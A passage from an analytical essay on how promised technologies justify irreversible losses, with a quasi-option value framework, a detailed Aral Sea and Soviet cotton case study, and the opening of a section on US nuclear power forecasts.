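# Promises of transformative technology as a justification for irreversible sacrifice

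## How a promised technology comes to justify a permanent loss

A technological promise is a claim that a technology will bring some benefit, which its backers use as a reason to act now. Governments and companies have made such promises for dams, canals, nuclear reactors and, in recent years, artificial intelligence (AI). Sometimes acting on the promise destroys something permanently. To grow cotton, Soviet planners diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea, and most of the sea dried up. Egypt built a dam whose reservoir flooded an inhabited valley. Some of the promised benefits were real, and rejecting a technology can also cause people permanent losses.

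For decisions like these, an irreversible loss is one that nobody can undo at any realistic cost within the lifetimes of the people who bear it. The definition needs such a limit because, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed in *Irreversibility* (2010), time runs only one way, so every loss is in a sense irreversible. He distinguishes the worry that a decision closes off later choices from the worry that the lost thing was unique, so that no payment really replaces it.

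The argument for accepting such a loss has a simple form:

1. A technology will bring a benefit, B.
2. Getting B requires a loss, L, now.
3. B is greater than L.
4. So the loss is worth accepting.

People routinely accept a permanent loss for the sake of a promised benefit, since almost any road or mine destroys something that nobody can put back. Some critics reject this reasoning outright because they object to sacrificing one group for another, however large the gain. Those who are willing to weigh gains against losses still have to check whether the benefit is overestimated, whether the loss is underestimated, whether the benefit was available without the loss, whether the people who lose are also the people who gain, and whether it would have been better to wait.

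### Counting the loss

Estimates of L are often too low because the benefit has a market price and much of the loss does not. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest that a government could clear for farming. Planners can be fairly sure what crops the land will yield. They know much less about what the standing forest is worth, because many millions of species have yet to be screened for useful information. If planners count only what they can price, they treat the unknown part of the loss as zero.

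Even careful cost studies leave out much of the loss. *Should we build more large dams?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2014) compared the budgets of 245 large dams with their final costs. To keep the two figures comparable, it excluded debt payments, later environmental repairs and the value of the land under the reservoirs. That is reasonable for a study of budgets, but a dam could be exactly on budget by this measure even if its full cost was far higher.

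The comparison of B with L also needs a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the project. Suppose a dam supplies a town with electricity. If the town would otherwise have had no electricity, the dam's benefit is the value of all the electricity it supplies. If a gas plant would have supplied the same power at a slightly higher price, the benefit is the difference in price plus any harm the gas plant would have done. Losses need a counterfactual too. If a fishery was already collapsing before the dam was built, the dam did not cause all of the loss.

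Because step 3 compares totals, it can also hide who loses. A project that gives a million people $100 each and takes $50,000 from each of a thousand others comes out $50 million ahead, but the thousand are ruined unless somebody compensates them. Ansar and colleagues cite a study of Indian irrigation dams by the economists Esther Duflo and Rohini Pande that found roughly this pattern. People downstream gained, people upstream lost, and the net economic benefit was modest at best.

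### Why forecasts of the benefit run high

Forecasts are well calibrated when the probabilities and benefits they state match what happens. Engineers who give each of a hundred projects a 90% chance of success are badly calibrated if only sixty succeed, although no single failure would prove it. Forecasts can also overstate the size of a benefit. The World Commission on Dams reported in 2000 that large hydropower dams generated on average 80% of their targeted power in their first year of commercial operation. Those targets were too optimistic on average, though first-year output is a rather narrow test because a plant may improve later.

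The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) offered an explanation for errors like this in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency. They coined the term "planning fallacy", which later writers use for the tendency to underestimate a plan's cost and duration and overestimate its benefits. In their account, planners look at the parts of their own plan and neglect how similar plans turned out. They discount each possible problem because it looks unlikely, even though the chance of at least one occurring can be high. If a building project faces ten independent sources of delay, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one delay is about 65%. Wishful thinking plays some part too, though Kahneman and Tversky noted that people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it.

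Their remedy was to ask how long such projects usually take, without trying to work out how this one might fail. Forecasters now call this the outside view, a forecast based on the results of a reference class, or set of completed, comparable projects. The forecaster picks the class, finds the spread of its outcomes, and places the new project within that spread. The stronger the evidence about the particular case, the further the forecast can move from the class average. If comparable schemes delivered 70% of their promised benefits on average, and nothing about the new scheme has predicted success in the past, then 70% is the best forecast for the new one, however good its plans look.

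Choosing the reference class takes judgment. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that someone predicting a book's sales could look at other books by the author, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general. A wider class gives better statistics but less close comparisons.

New technologies make this choice much harder. Kahneman and Tversky listed the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 among the questions for which hardly any relevant record existed. Their partial solution was to compare a different quantity. Even if two development projects have nothing in common in their absolute costs, one can still compare their cost overruns as percentages of the estimates at approval. Kahneman and Tversky also warned that a problem looks more unusual to people who know it in detail or are deeply involved in it, as most inventors and promoters are. So a promoter's claim that a technology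 is unprecedented is weak evidence that the past is irrelevant.

Kahneman and Tversky described their procedures as suggestions that had not yet been systematically evaluated. Bent Flyvbjerg, who co-wrote the dam study, later developed the outside view into a working method for infrastructure. *From Nobel Prize to project management* records that in 2005 the American Planning Association encouraged planners to use it alongside traditional forecasting and called it beneficial for non-routine projects. Critics reply that it may reveal little about rare megaprojects unlike any built before. Ansar and colleagues accept that this is a known problem but deny that it makes the method useless. The critics seem to have a point about truly new technologies, which have no completed cases to study. But people also made large promises about earlier technologies, and the outcomes can at least show in which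 direction those promises tended to be wrong.

Some bad forecasts are deliberate. In strategic misrepresentation, planners knowingly make forecasts too favorable to win approval for a project. Ansar and colleagues say that delusion and deception reinforce each other and are hard to tell apart in practice. The distinction still matters when choosing a remedy, because a better forecasting method helps an honest planner but does little to stop a dishonest one. Changing the incentives helps with dishonesty but doesn't fully solve it. Ansar and colleagues cite evidence from China that better incentives made biased forecasts less frequent and, to a lesser extent, smaller, but did not eliminate them.

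### What waiting is worth

Even if the forecasts are honest and well calibrated, and B still exceeds L on average, going ahead today can be a mistake.

*The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (1972), by Anthony Fisher and colleagues, examined whether Hells Canyon, the deepest gorge in North America, should be preserved or developed. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, then identified a general error in how analysts handled such choices. The analysts replaced each uncertain future benefit with its average and compared the averages. When a decision is irreversible and better information is coming, this method makes them commit too often, even if they don't particularly dislike risk.

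An invented example shows why. A project is certain to cause a loss of 60 and is equally likely to bring a gain of 200 or nothing. Acting now is worth 0.5 × 200 − 60 = 40 on average, so the usual rule is to go ahead. But suppose the planners can wait one period, find out whether the project would succeed, and build only if it would. Half the time they gain 200 − 60 = 140, and otherwise they neither gain nor lose anything. If they value a gain one period later at 0.9 of the same gain today, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 140 = 63 on average, which is more than the 40 from acting now.

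Of that 63, 36 does not depend on learning, because planners who waited and learned nothing would face the same gamble one period later, worth 0.9 × 40 = 36. The remaining 63 − 36 = 27 is the quasi-option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open because better information will arrive. It can also be calculated directly, since learning saves the planners from losing 60 for nothing, which would happen half the time, and 0.9 × 0.5 × 60 = 27.

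It would be easy to compare the 27 with the 40 and conclude that the planners should act now. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the correct rule: act now only if the value of acting exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of being able to act later without learning. Here 40 is less than 27 + 36. Arrow and Fisher treated the quasi-option value as a kind of tax on irreversible development, which leads to the same decision. Taking 27 from the 40 leaves 13, which is less than the 36 from waiting. (The OECD chapter uses the same term for a slightly different quantity, the gain over the best choice without waiting, which is 63 − 40 = 23 here.)

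The result depends on irreversibility. If the planners could build now and immediately recover all 60 if the project failed, building now would be worth 0.5 × 140 = 70, and they would have no reason to wait.

Waiting does not always win, even with an irreversible loss. Arrow and Fisher never claimed that irreversible actions are off limits, a point that Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, had to repeat when a critic read them otherwise. Changing one number at a time in the example shows where the balance tips:

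| | Act now | Wait and learn | Wait without learning | Quasi-option value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 40 | 63 | 36 | 27 |
| Chance of success 0.9 | 120 | 113.4 | 108 | 5.4 |
| Later values count at 0.5 | 40 | 35 | 20 | 15 |

When success is very likely, there is little to learn by waiting, and delay mostly postpones the benefit. With the other numbers unchanged, acting now is better once the chance of success passes about 0.81. It is also better if later values count for less than about 0.57 of present ones, for whatever reason. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a weight of 0.9 corresponds to a delay of about two years, and 0.57 to more than eleven. An advocate of acting now can therefore reasonably argue that the benefit is nearly certain or that delay would greatly reduce its value, but these are factual claims that need evidence.

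*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) models how far benefits should exceed costs before an investor commits to a project. In the model, the project's value drifts at random over time and the investor can commit at any moment. The paper's opening example is a canal through Everglades National Park in Florida. With an interest rate of 2%, no expected growth in the benefits and a variance of 0.02 a year (swings of about 14%), the best policy is to wait until the present value of the benefits is twice that of the costs, a benefit-cost ratio of 2 instead of the usual threshold of 1.

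Few studies have tried to measure quasi-option value in real cases, and their estimates of its size differ. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of tropical forest in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty did justify more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. A survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa implied that they valued the chance to learn for a year at more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. Neither result transfers easily to a dam or a reactor, but the Costa Rican study suggests that getting B and L roughly right may matter more than refining the value of delay.

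### Waiting must teach something

The most important condition, which the example assumed, is that the planners learn the answer while they wait. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, states that the option to postpone has value only because of this learning. Without it, waiting in the example is worth 36 and acting is worth 40. The learning must also be able to change the decision. If a ministry will build the dam whatever the surveys find, the surveys add nothing to the value of delay.

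Promoters of a new technology can reasonably reply that nobody will know whether it works until somebody builds it. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning, and they agree that it strengthens the case for some development. Their example is offshore oil, where a company has to drill to find out what is there. Independent learning, such as research on the medicinal properties of wild plants, can go ahead without clearing the forest. They think independent learning is more common in environmental disputes, because the main doubts there are about the damage. With a promised technology, the benefit is also in doubt, so the promoters' reply carries more weight than it would in a dispute about a forest. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, similarly argues about releasing genetically modified organisms that if only an irreversible commitment brings new information,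 the case for holding back can disappear.

Even if building is the only way to learn, a small trial may be enough. Suppose that in the example a trial at one-tenth of full size would reveal the answer, and that losses and payoffs shrink in proportion. The trial itself is worth 4. If it succeeds, the remaining nine-tenths bring 126 one period later, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 126 = 56.7 today. The total is about 61, far better than the 40 from building everything at once and almost as good as learning for free. "We have to build it to find out" is therefore an argument for a small trial wherever one is possible. However, some projects can't be built in parts, and some trials don't reveal what happens at full size.

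Waiting can also do permanent harm. In the OECD chapter's example of climate change, governments that delay emission cuts until the science improves avoid spending money they can't recover on measures they may not need, but warming continues in the meantime and some of its damage is also irreversible. A fair comparison has to count that damage against waiting.

### Questions to ask of each promise

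A bad outcome does not prove that a decision was bad. A project with a 90% chance of success fails one time in ten, and a reckless gamble sometimes pays off. To judge the people who decided, one has to look at what they had in front of them, including the warnings they received, the alternatives they turned down and the results of similar projects. The questions to put to each case are these:

- What did the backers promise, and by when?
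- What did the technology deliver that people would not have had without it?
- What did the project destroy for good?
- Who paid, and did they share in the benefit?
- What did the decision-makers know at the time, and what could they have found out by waiting or by starting small?

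## The Aral Sea and Soviet cotton

The Aral Sea is a salt lake in the deserts of Central Asia, which Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan now share. No river flows out of it. The Amu Darya and Syr Darya rivers bring it water from mountains far to the southeast, and until 1960 they brought almost exactly as much as evaporated. The sea then covered 68,000 square kilometers, making it the fourth-largest lake in the world.

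Soviet officials had long thought it wasteful to let the Amu Darya and Syr Darya flow into the Aral Sea. Siegelbaum, in *Desiccation of the Aral Sea*, quotes the head of the Uzbek Communist Party complaining in 1939 that the Amu Darya deposited its water "without benefit" into the sea. In October 1961, in a speech reproduced by the Marxists Internet Archive, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told a party congress that the country's task was to expand its irrigated land from 9 million hectares to about 28 million. The schemes he listed for the basins of the two rivers totaled about 3.5 million hectares, mainly for cotton and rice.

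A year later, in September 1962, a state design institute quantified the promise in a forecast that Sokolov (1987) quotes in *Fate of the Aral Sea*. The basin's farmed area and its cotton and rice harvests would double, and meat production would quadruple. Irrigation would take just over 70 cubic kilometers of water a year instead of 40.

The geographer Philip Micklin reports in *Desiccation of the Aral Sea* (1988) that the planners predicted the sea would shrink substantially, and that a number of experts thought this worthwhile because a cubic meter of river water would earn far more on the fields than in the sea. These experts thought it both inevitable and desirable that the sea would eventually shrink to a remnant of brine. According to Hanks, in *Louder than Words*, some Soviet scientists and policymakers called the Aral "nature's mistake".

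### What a cubic meter of water was worth

A rough calculation that counts only cotton and fish shows why the case for irrigation looked decisive. In 1960 irrigation in the basin consumed about 40 cubic kilometers of water on 5 million hectares, or 8,000 cubic meters per hectare. Official figures in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Agriculture under Brezhnev* put the average cotton yield in 1959–65 at 2,060 kilograms per hectare, so a cubic meter of water grew roughly 260 grams of raw cotton. The rivers delivered about 55 cubic kilometers a year to the sea, where the 1957 catch was 48,000 metric tons, or less than one gram of fish per cubic meter of inflow.

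The experts counted only the tangible economic benefits of the sea. They gave no value to its effect on the local climate, the groundwater levels it maintained around its shores, or the roughly 10 billion tons of salt it kept under water. The rivers also fed two large deltas, where local people used the forests, pastures and reed beds. An average value per cubic meter is also misleading, because the catch does not fall in proportion to the water diverted. As inflow drops, the sea gets saltier until most of the fish die, so the water that keeps it just fresh enough for them is worth much more than the average.

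Two scientific predictions made it easier to ignore these effects. The first was that the exposed seabed would not blow away. Some scientists expected the shrinking sea to leave behind only calcium salts at first, which do little harm to plants, and later the more toxic sodium salts, which would form a crust too hard for the wind to lift. A few optimists suggested farming the seabed. The second was that the sea affected the climate so little that nobody beyond the immediate shore would notice its shrinking.

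The theory that a protective crust would form as the Aral dried had some evidence behind it. The Uzbek geographers Akramov and Rafiqov note in *The Aral Asks for Help* (1986) that such crusts had formed on small dried lakes near the Aral and Caspian coasts. But they explain that the Aral could behave differently, because in winter its waves could wash ashore a sodium sulfate mineral that would dry in summer into a light powder, which the wind quickly carries off. Micklin reported that by 1988 there was still no sign of a protective crust.

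### How the sea shrank

Micklin's annual averages, in cubic kilometers, show the change:

| Period | River inflow | Rain and snow | Evaporation | Net change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1926–60 | 55.2 | 8.2 | 64.1 | −0.7 |
| 1960–70 | 42.8 | 8.4 | 63.3 | −12.2 |
| 1970–85 | 16.3 | 6.6 | 56.2 | −33.3 |

When inflow falls, a lake with no outlet shrinks until evaporation from its surface, minus the rain that falls on it, equals the inflow. In 1970–85, this net evaporation removed about 0.92 meters of water a year. At that rate, a total inflow of 10 cubic kilometers a year could maintain a sea of only about 11,000 square kilometers. Kenneth Frederick of the research institute Resources for the Future, writing in *Resources* magazine in 1991, gave almost the same answer, 16% of the 1960 area. Planners in 1960 could have done this simple calculation for any level of irrigation they were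 considering.

Micklin concluded that irrigation withdrawals were the main cause of the Aral Sea's decline, and that the decline was the fastest in 1,300 years. Dry years also contributed. Those in the 1970s, above all 1974–75, cut the flow from the mountains by around 27% compared with the preceding 45 years, and the early 1980s were dry too. The sea's level had also varied by at least 20 meters over the previous 10,000 years, partly because people had diverted the rivers before.

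Earlier irrigation was a poor guide to how the new schemes would affect the Aral Sea. Farmers had increased the irrigated area from about 3 million hectares in 1900 to 5 million in 1960 with no measurable effect on the sea, because the canals mostly took water that would otherwise have evaporated from flooded land in the deltas. By the 1960s, little of that water was left to divert. The new schemes also lay in deserts, where dry soil soaked up huge volumes of water before crops could use it, and many drained into hollows instead of back to the rivers. The Karakum Canal, which runs 1,300 kilometers into the desert, took 225 cubic kilometers from the Amu Darya between 1956 and 1986, equal to a fifth of the sea's volume in 1960.

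By early 1987 the sea's level had fallen by 13 meters and its volume by two-thirds. Its salinity had risen from about 10 grams per liter to 27.

### What the region lost

Twenty of the 24 native fish species had disappeared by the early 1980s, and the commercial catch had fallen to zero. Micklin writes that 60,000 jobs were reportedly connected, directly or indirectly, with the fishery in the 1950s. Siegelbaum counts only 3,000 people employed in commercial fishing in the late 1960s. The figures cover different dates and probably different kinds of work, so the larger one is best read as a generous estimate of everyone who depended on the fishery. The government kept the cannery open in Muynak, a former port, by supplying it with frozen fish from the Barents Sea. Ellis (1990), in *A Soviet sea, killed by an obsession with 'white gold'*, found 900 people still working there on fish shipped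 1,750 miles by rail.

The deltas were damaged at least as badly, and a comparison of cotton with fish would have left those losses out. The riverside forest in the Amu Darya delta covered an estimated 13,000 square kilometers in the 1950s and had shrunk by half by 1980. Pastures and hayfields there lost 81% of their area. Trappers took 650,000 muskrat skins in 1960 and about 2,500 a year by the mid-1980s.

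The predictions about dust and climate also failed. Satellite images first showed major dust storms in 1975, and scientists confirmed 29 large ones by 1981, most of which blew over the Amu Darya delta. At Kungrad, about 100 kilometers south of the sea, average May temperatures were about 3°C higher in 1960–81 than in 1935–60, and October temperatures were lower. The growing season in the northern delta became ten days shorter, which forced plantations there to switch to rice from cotton, the crop the program was supposed to promote.

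Micklin reports an estimate that the wind carried 43 million tons of salt a year off the dry seabed. Many later accounts repeat this number, but it is doubtful. Spread over the 150,000 to 200,000 square kilometers where the salt supposedly landed, it would be two to three tons per hectare. Akramov and Rafiqov cite a preliminary calculation of a little over half a ton per hectare for the Amu Darya delta, which lay directly downwind and should have received more than the average.

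Estimates of the monetary damage are weaker still. Micklin found no accurate figures, only attempts that are hard to reconcile. K. I. Lapkin and E. D. Rakhimov put the total damage in Uzbekistan at 5.4 to 5.7 billion rubles in 1979. I. P. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated in 1983 that the lower Amu Darya was losing 92.6 million rubles a year, 42% of it in agriculture. Akramov and Rafiqov give the same 92.6 million as the loss in 1980 but attribute it to fishing, hunting, muskrat farming and shipping, and don't mention agriculture. A popular article by V. Kovalev put losses for the whole region at 1.5 to 2 billion rubles a year but didn't explain how the figure was calculated.

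In the 1983 estimate, worse living and working conditions accounted for 6% of the damage, or less than 6 million rubles a year. Meanwhile, the government was spending 200 million rubles on a single pipeline to bring safe water to the city of Nukus.

### Health

People near the sea were clearly in poor health, but how much of this the sea's retreat caused is much harder to determine. Infant mortality in Karakalpakstan, the Uzbek region south of the sea, was about 60 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s, the highest rate in the Soviet Union. *The vanishing Aral Sea*, an article in the journal of the Norwegian Medical Association, gives 60 to 110 per 1,000 for the Aral Sea area in the late 1990s, compared with 48 for Uzbekistan as a whole. It also reports that schoolchildren in Aralsk, the former port on the Kazakh side, had more of the pesticide DDT in their blood than children elsewhere in Kazakhstan.

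DDT came from the farms and would have been there even if the sea had stayed full. United Nations University's *The technical system of cotton monoculture* attributes many infant deaths in Central Asia to intestinal infections, which doctors often recorded as pneumonia. It also describes places where most people drank from irrigation canals and ditches. Researchers have found clear links between people's exposure to persistent pollutants and the amounts in their bodies, but no clear link between dust and children's lung function.

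Some of the striking figures from the time are less dramatic when examined closely. A researcher in Nukus told Ellis that throat cancer cases at a local clinic had risen from 74 in 1959 to 366, while the population had grown two and a half times. On those figures the rate doubled, and better diagnosis could explain some of the increase. *Socio-economic and public health impacts of climate change* (2022), based on a survey in one Kazakh district, found steady population growth and "no catastrophic situation". That district is on the side that later regained some of its sea, so the finding can't be generalized to Karakalpakstan, but it does count against describing the whole region as uninhabitable.

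How much of the harm to health came from dust, pesticides or dirty water matters less for judging the decision than for medicine. All three came with the cotton program, and the planners left them out of their comparison.

### What the cotton program delivered

The program did produce a great deal of cotton. Hanks reports that Uzbekistan's harvest of raw cotton rose from 2.95 million tons in 1960 to 5.16 million in 1985, and that Turkmenistan's more than tripled. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Economy xii. In Tajikistan* gives that republic's harvest as 0.4 million tons in 1960 and 1 million in 1980. The Soviet Union met its own cotton needs and earned hard currency from exports.

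The forecast of 1962 can be set against the results a generation later:

| | Forecast in 1962 | Result by the mid-1980s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irrigated area in the basin | Up 100% | Up about 50% |
| Water for irrigation, per year | Just over 70 cubic kilometers | About 90 cubic kilometers |
| Cotton harvest | Up 100% | Up 75% in Uzbekistan, more in Turkmenistan and Tajikistan |

In his reckoning for the newspaper *Literaturnaia gazeta*, Sokolov wrote that the cotton harvest had not doubled. That is true of Uzbekistan, but the cotton forecast was close when its neighbors are included. Food production, however, fell short. Sokolov found that Central Asia produced 26% less meat per person than the medical norm, and 53% less fruit and grapes. In Tajikistan, the land under grain had shrunk to a third of its pre-1917 area, and the republic had to import cereals in bulk.

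Investigators found that Uzbek officials had reported 4.5 million tons of cotton that did not exist between 1978 and 1983 and collected 4 billion rubles for it. The false reports also make it harder to tell how much the land was wearing out. Frederick reports in *Resources* that cotton yields in Central Asia fell by 19% between 1976–80 and 1987, with farms growing 7% less cotton on 15% more land. Salt in the soil was one cause, since 60% of Uzbekistan's irrigated land had moderate to strong salinity problems by 1985. But the earlier yields probably included the nonexistent cotton, so the true decline was likely smaller.

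The fraud figures of 4 billion rubles for 4.5 million tons imply a price of roughly 890 rubles a ton. At that price, Uzbekistan's extra 2.2 million tons in 1985 was worth about 2 billion rubles a year. This far exceeds the estimated damage of 92.6 million rubles a year on the lower Amu Darya, but Kovalev's estimate of 1.5 to 2 billion for the whole region would cancel most or all of the gain, even before the cost of canals, fertilizer and labor. Because the prices are official and the damage estimates are poor, this comparison is not enough to show whether the country came out ahead. It does suggest that the planners' main error was underestimating the loss, though they also overstated the benefit by a much smaller amount.

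The forecasters' most damaging error about the farms was underestimating how much water they would use. The forecast implied about 7,000 cubic meters per hectare. By 1980, according to Micklin's figures, irrigation was consuming 80 cubic kilometers on 6.5 million hectares, or about 12,000 cubic meters per hectare. Frederick blames the incentives, because farms had production targets to meet and little reason to save water. If the farms had kept to the forecast 70 cubic kilometers, the other 10 would have been enough to maintain a sea of about 11,000 square kilometers, by the earlier arithmetic.

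The people who grew the cotton earned little from it. Incomes in Uzbekistan were about half those in other parts of the Soviet Union, according to Ellis. In 1987 a collective farmer earned 8 kopeks for each kilogram picked by hand, while city residents sent to help received 30 on top of their regular wages. Only 12% of Uzbekistan's cotton went to mills in the republic, so most of the processing jobs were elsewhere.

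Water Unites' *Water usage and management in the Soviet Union* notes that the irrigation policy was also meant to develop the country's poorest region and supply its fast-growing rural population. The World Bank study *Irrigation in Central Asia* (Bucknell, Klychnikova and colleagues, 2003) estimated that about 22 million people depended directly or indirectly on irrigated farming in the basin's five countries, and that without irrigation much of the land would gradually revert to desert scrub. The Eurasian Development Bank's *Efficient Irrigation and Water Conservation in Central Asia* attributes nearly 66% of the region's farm output to irrigated land. These figures cover all irrigation, including the 5 million hectares that farmers were already watering in 1960 without harm to the sea, so only part of this livelihood came from the irrigation that shrank it.

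By the late 1980s that dependence had become the main argument against reversing course. Polad Polad-Zade, a deputy minister for water projects, told Ellis that the government could halve the irrigated area at once, but asked what the people working there would eat. The question was fair, and each new canal had made it harder to answer by increasing that dependence.

### Warnings and the decision to continue

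A few scientists had warned of serious harm before the sea level began to fall. Micklin says that planners ignored them and that the harm was worse than even they had predicted. The novelist Raushan Tuliagakov, a member of a committee to save the sea, told Ellis that people knew of the problem as early as 1960 but were not allowed to discuss it, and that officials punished those who did.

The planners could perhaps claim honest uncertainty about the crust and the climate in 1960, but not by the mid-1970s. Satellite images first showed the big dust storms in 1975, when the sea still had about 70% of its water and over 80% of its area. Irrigation schemes can be built one canal at a time, so the government could have stopped expanding while it studied the damage. Instead, the irrigated area grew by more than a million hectares between 1980 and 1987. In October 1984 the party's Central Committee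 adopted a land program to add another 1.5 to 1.7 million hectares in Uzbekistan alone by 2000. This expansion would need at least 18 to 20 more cubic kilometers of water a year. Because the evidence of damage did not change the plan, the chance to learn from it had no quasi-option value.

Compromises that needed much less water were available. Since the 1970s, engineers had suggested using dikes to keep one part of the sea fresh while giving up the rest. Most of the early designs needed 25 to 30 cubic kilometers of inflow a year, but a 1986 proposal would have preserved 12,000 square kilometers at a salinity of 8 grams per liter with only 8 or 9 cubic kilometers a year. That inflow was about 8% of what irrigators withdrew in 1987.

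### Water from Siberia

The government's larger response to the shortage was a second technological promise. Engineers planned to take water from the Ob and Irtysh rivers, which flow north through Siberia to the Arctic, and send it 2,500 kilometers south to the Amu Darya using dams, pumping stations and a canal. The first stage would have carried 27 cubic kilometers a year. Micklin explains in *The Siberian Water Transfer Schemes* (2014) that from 1960 to the mid-1980s, the plan's backers saw it mainly as a way to expand irrigation, with more water for the sea as a secondary aim.

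Even if all the water from the scheme's first stage had gone to the Aral Sea, it would have done little more than keep the sea at its 1987 size, which required about 30 cubic kilometers of river inflow a year. But while the scheme was still a possibility, officials could treat the shortage as temporary. Akramov and Rafiqov described the damage in unsparing detail, yet in June 1986 they still recommended bringing in water from other regions.

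Two months later the Communist Party and the government ordered all design and construction to stop. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had become leader in March 1985, and his advisers thought the project was a poor investment and that local measures would be cheaper. A group of Russian writers and some scientists had campaigned against it for years because they expected it to damage the north. The Soviet Union thus refused a large and uncertain environmental sacrifice in Siberia after it had already accepted one in Central Asia on the assumption that more water could be found. Central Asian governments have continued to promote the canal, but Micklin thinks the collapse of the Soviet Union has probably doomed it.

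### The northern sea

As the water fell, the sea split in two, and in 2005 Kazakhstan completed the Kok-Aral (or Kokaral) dam between the two parts. The dam keeps the Syr Darya's water in the smaller northern part instead of letting it run south and evaporate. The northern level rose quickly and the salinity fell, and valuable native fish such as pike-perch returned. Hanks reports a catch of more than 7,000 tons in 2016, about 15% of the 1957 catch for the entire sea.

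The recovery has continued. Kemelova (2026), in *Kazakhstan Steps Up Aral Restoration, Water Infrastructure and Conservation Reforms*, gives the northern sea's volume in July 2026 as 23.5 cubic kilometers and its salinity as 7.9 grams per kilogram, somewhat fresher than the whole sea was in 1960. Fishermen landed 4,200 tons in the first half of the year. *Shimoliy Orolga suv qaytmoqda* (2026), a report on the Uzbek news site UZ24, puts the volume in 2022 at 18.9 cubic kilometers, so the sea has grown by roughly a quarter in four years. Some of the official numbers may be unreliable, since they put the total inflow since October 2025 at 1.4 cubic kilometers in July but 1.2 in August, and a running total cannot fall. Kazakhstan and the World Bank have prepared a second phase, which would rebuild the dam and raise the volume to 34 cubic kilometers. Local fishermen are asking the government to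 enforce the limits on farms' water use more strictly.

That target is about 3% of the water the Aral held in 1960. A small part of the sea can support a useful fishery because fish need water of the right salinity more than they need a large lake. For the same reason, the dike proposals of the 1970s and 1980s deserved more attention than they got.

Most of the loss remains. Orynbassar, Nagabhatla and colleagues (2026) describe the southern sea as almost completely dried out. Its eastern basin disappeared in 2014. According to Hanks, the sea would need at least a century to regain its 1960 volume even if upstream countries immediately stopped taking water from both rivers, which none of them can afford to do.

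## Nuclear power and electricity "too cheap to meter"

Soviet planners were almost right about the cotton harvest but badly underestimated the damage. US forecasts for nuclear power were more wrong about the benefit than about the harm. At the height of its optimism, the government expected about ten times as much nuclear capacity as utilities eventually built.

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told science writers that the next generation would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter" at home. He also expected that generation to know famine only as history, travel safely at great speed and live far longer. The AEC ran the nuclear weapons program, was developing the first civilian power reactors and would soon propose digging a harbor with nuclear explosives, so people had some reason to take its chairman's forecasts as policy.

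Strauss did not name the source of this electricity, and his defenders have argued that he meant fusion, which joins light atoms and which no power company yet uses. All of today's nuclear plants use fission, which splits heavy atoms such as uranium. The AEC had a secret fusion program that Strauss championed but could not mention in public. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), rejects this defense in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter*. He found nothing in Strauss's papers to suggest that the speech was about fusion, and the suggestions Strauss's staff made for it were about fission reactors. When reporters asked Strauss a few days later about commercial power from "atomic piles", an old name for fission reactors, he repeated the prediction and said the day might be "close at hand". When he revealed the fusion program in 1955, he called fusion power a very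 long-range prospect.

Wellock also found that Strauss was speaking for himself. Strauss told the science writers that a serious government body should not make predictions, but that he would make a few as a private person. The power industry disliked the phrase. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating, a utility, called it "a myth" because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill, an objection that anyone who knew the industry could have made in 1954. If fuel accounts for a fifth of the bill, free fuel lowers the bill by only a fifth, because the customer still pays for the plant, the wires and the staff.

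Strauss did not use his prediction to demand a crash program either. In June 1956, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Development of Atom Power*, he said it would be foolish to start an all-out program of atomic power stations just to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. "Too cheap to meter" is therefore a poor example of a promise that drove decisions. The official forecasts of nuclear capacity influenced governments and utilities much more.

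### The forecasts that guided investment

In March 1962 President Kennedy asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a new look at nuclear power, and that November it sent him *Civilian Nuclear Power* (1962). The report projected 5 gigawatts of US nuclear capacity by 1970 and 40 by 1980. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt. The Energy Information Administration's *Monthly Energy Review* (2018) puts actual capacity at 7.0 and 51.8 gigawatts in those years, so the first major forecast was too low.

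Later forecasts for 1980 were far too high. Goodman and Krymm, in *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, collected them in 1975:

| Year of forecast | US capacity expected in 1980 (gigawatts) | Forecast divided by outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1962 | 40 | 0.8 |
| 1964 | 75 | 1.4 |
| 1966 | 95 | 1.8 |
| 1967 | 145 | 2.8 |
| 1970 | 150 | 2.9 |
| 1971 | 151 | 2.9 |
| 1972 | 132 | 2.5 |
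| 1974 | 102 | 2.0 |

The most accurate of these forecasts was made 18 years ahead, although forecasts normally improve as the date gets closer. Even in December 1974, the AEC's lowest estimate for 1980 was 85 gigawatts.

After 1962, utilities started ordering reactors in large numbers. In December 1963, a New Jersey company chose a nuclear plant over a fossil-fuel one on cost alone, the first US utility to do so without government help. *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* (Gielecki and Hewlett, 1994) explains that Westinghouse and General Electric sold some early plants at fixed prices and then had to absorb large unexpected costs. Utilities ordered an average of 23 units a year between 1965 and 1973. The forecasters were counting orders that buyers had placed before anyone knew what the plants would cost. Up to 1970, complete cost information was available for only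 five large plants, and nobody published a statistical analysis of nuclear construction costs until 1974.

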